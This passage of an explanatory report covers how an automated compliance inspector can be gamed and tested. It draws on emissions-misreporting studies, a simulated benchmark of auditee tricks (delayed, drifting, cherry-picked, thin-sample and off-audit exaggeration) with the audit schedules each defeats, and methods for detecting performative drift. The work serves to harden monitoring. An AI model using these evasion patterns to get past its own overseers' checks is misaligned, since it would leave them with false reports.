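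Karplus and colleagues call this suggestive of misreporting. They also looked at gaps, averaging 19 days, when plants reported no data because their pollution controls weren't working properly. In key regions after the deadline, reported compliance improved substantially after these gaps, while elsewhere it hardly changed. But plants may also have moved production to dirtier units that had no instruments, which would deceive the regulator without falsifying readings. The researchers found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions.

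The key-region result also seems to depend on only about seven plants, since the key regions supplied 190 of the 901 monthly observations from all 35 plants. With so few plants, the satellite could have missed a real fall of up to about 17%, though not one as large as the plants reported.

The study doesn't estimate how strongly plants were deterred from falsifying readings, but it gives some idea of their incentives. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the standard, so a plant that couldn't comply had a reason to lie. Yet the share of hourly readings in key regions that met the limit fell from 100% to about 50% after the deadline. Plants would have had no reason to report violations if lying had been easy and safe, so some of them must have found it difficult, risky or wrong.

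Monitoring in China has also improved conduct. *Informed Enforcement* uses the government's criteria for assigning new air pollution monitors to separate the monitors' effect from other changes. Officials enforced the rules against local firms more often, and total pollution fell. Better results after an inspector starts work may therefore be partly real, rather than all gaming.

### Firms under repeated audits

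None of these studies compares different ways of auditing the same party year after year. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, do this in a simulation. A firm reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. It also reports n, the number of cases behind the figure. In some rounds an auditor compares the reported figure r with the true one and flags the report if the difference is more than

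1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

Chance alone would produce a difference larger than the margin about 5% of the time. If r is 0.5, the margin is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100 cases.

The simulated firm uses one of five strategies:

- Delay: it reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it adds 0.05 to the true figure in every round.
- Cherry-pick: it draws five noisy estimates of the figure, standing for different definitions, and reports the highest.
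- Attrition: when the true figure is below 0.40, it bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 0.05.
- Off-audit drift: it reports honestly in rounds that it knows the auditor will check and adds 0.05 in the others.

The auditor has five policies. The first three are to check once, to check every third round, and to check four rounds drawn at random and announced in advance. Under the fourth, it checks every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, it checks every fourth round until it sees a gap above 0.04, then checks every round.

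The table gives the average round in which the auditor first flagged a report. Rounds are numbered 0 to 11, and an undetected run counts as 12.

| Strategy | One check | Every third round | Random, announced | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
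| Off-audit drift | never | never | never | never | never |

Burnat and Davidson prove a lemma that explains the last two rows. It applies when the auditor chooses in advance which rounds to check and relies only on the margin above, and when the exaggeration exceeds the margin at 1,000 cases but not at 100, as 0.05 does. If the auditor skips any round, the firm can exaggerate in that round without risk. If the auditor checks every round, the firm can report on only 100 cases each time, which keeps the exaggeration within the margin.

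More frequent checks therefore don't solve the problem of weak evidence. Requiring a minimum sample does, but it also flags an honest firm that has only a few cases. Escalation limits the damage from constant exaggeration, because once it is triggered, the auditor checks every later round. It does nothing against off-audit drift, because the audited rounds look honest and never trigger it.

The results change when the auditor draws its four rounds at random and keeps them private. A firm that exaggerates in every round is caught in round 1.3 on average. A firm that guesses which four rounds will be audited, and reports honestly only in those, is caught in round 2.1 on average. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. The guessing firm escapes only if it picks exactly the right four rounds out of 12, a chance of 1 in 495. But a firm that exaggerates only once, in a round picked at random, escapes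 two times out of three. A private timetable is therefore much better at catching persistent misreporting than a single violation, which may be all a state needs to complete a banned training run.

Frequent checks also lead to false flags against honest firms. With 1,000 cases behind every report, an honest firm has about a 5% chance of a false flag at each check and a 17% to 20% chance of at least one over four checks. A stricter margin lowers the four-check chance to at most 6.5%, but an auditor who checks every third round then takes until round 4.2 instead of 2.7 to catch cherry-picking.

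The benchmark is entirely synthetic. Burnat and Davidson didn't fit it to data from any platform, and they chose some values, including the 0.05 exaggeration, so that the mechanisms would operate. They don't give the firm payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, so the results can't show which strategy a rational firm would choose or how common each strategy is. The auditor also learns the true figure whenever it checks, which few real auditors can do. Audit theory covers the missing incentives, and the benchmark is more useful as a list of tricks to test an inspector against.

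### Telling performative drift from ordinary drift

The records an inspector receives may change for reasons unrelated to the inspector. A data centre might report lower power use because it has bought more efficient chips. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call this intrinsic drift, as opposed to performative drift, which the model's own predictions cause. Retraining is a sensible response to new chips, but if the parties are responding to the inspector, refitting can leave the inspector with a poor line, such as the 56 in the worked example.

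Ordinary methods for detecting change can't distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested one method that monitors the data and one that monitors the model's error rate. When the model influenced its own data, the first method reliably detected all but the weakest performative drift, but it would have flagged intrinsic drift too. The second detected nothing, because the drift in their simulations didn't raise the error rate. An inspector that tracks only its errors could miss drift for the same reason.

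Their own method is an experiment that divides the range of a feature into bands and gives alternate bands opposite verdicts, whatever the truth about each case. After a set number of cases, it swaps the verdicts. If parties respond to verdicts, the records will change in step with the swaps, whereas more efficient chips would change the records whether or not the verdicts were swapped. A statistical test then compares periods when the verdicts matched the truth with periods when they didn't.

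In simulations with 100,000 cases, the method usually detected strong performative drift, even when intrinsic drift was also present. It had trouble when intrinsic changes came faster than the swaps. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without performative drift, a high rate for a test with a 1% threshold. It failed on a credit card dataset where only 0.17% of cases were in the rarer class, and treaty violations might be just as rare. It also needs to start before the parties and the model have settled, because the records stop changing after that. All the responses were simulated, as in most experiments on performative prediction.

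The method also requires deliberately giving some parties wrong verdicts, which Gower-Winter and colleagues admit may be unethical or infeasible. No treaty would allow an inspector to accuse a compliant state as an experiment. But an inspector that changes its passing line for some other reason can learn from the change. If the line in the worked example moves from 50 to 55, the heap moves to 55 and the empty range below it moves from 40–50 to 45–55. More efficient chips wouldn't move both by exactly five points. Zou's comparison with sites that measured every day suggests another approach, checking whether the records of similar firms outside the agreement changed too.

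Even a clear finding of performative drift doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement, because both are responses to the inspector.

### What a trial of an AI inspector should measure

A trial needs both records from before the parties adapt and independent measurements of the same facilities from that period, such as power use from the electricity company. Reports and independent measurements rarely agree exactly even when everyone is honest, so the designer has to know the usual difference to recognise an unusual one later.

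The designer should then write down what the theory predicts, including the size of the heap, the share of violators that will pass and how much compliant parties will spend. Otherwise almost any result can seem to confirm the theory afterwards. Testers who try to beat the inspector before deployment should include tricks like those in the benchmark. The designer should also run the inspector on records from parties known to be compliant, with as many checks as it will make in practice, because a small chance of a false accusation on each check adds up.

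Once the inspector is in use, the most important measurement is a random audit of parties that passed. If 300 random audits find no violators, the designer can be 95% confident that violators make up less than about 1% of the parties that pass. The designer should also record how many compliant parties failed and how much the other compliant parties spent to pass. The designer should repeat these measurements for years, because gaming can go undetected that long. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software was in cars from the 2009 model year, and the EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015.

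Comparing watched and unwatched times can work for a single facility, but only if the gap is large. Suppose a data centre's daily power use varies by about 10% around its average, and the inspector has independent readings for 60 announced inspection days and 300 other days. The gap must be at least about 2.8% to be distinguishable from chance variation. The inspector would easily notice a gap of 7%, like the one Zou found in counties near the limit, but would probably miss one of 1.6%. It could look for smaller gaps by combining readings from many facilities.

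The results can also show which assumption was wrong. If parties raise their scores more than predicted, either gaining a point takes less effort or money than the designer thought, or a pass is worth more. If violators pass by wide margins and scores don't bunch just above the line, the violators probably have a way of cheating that gets a high score as easily as a low one, as Volkswagen did. The designer should then fund surprise checks before adjusting the line.
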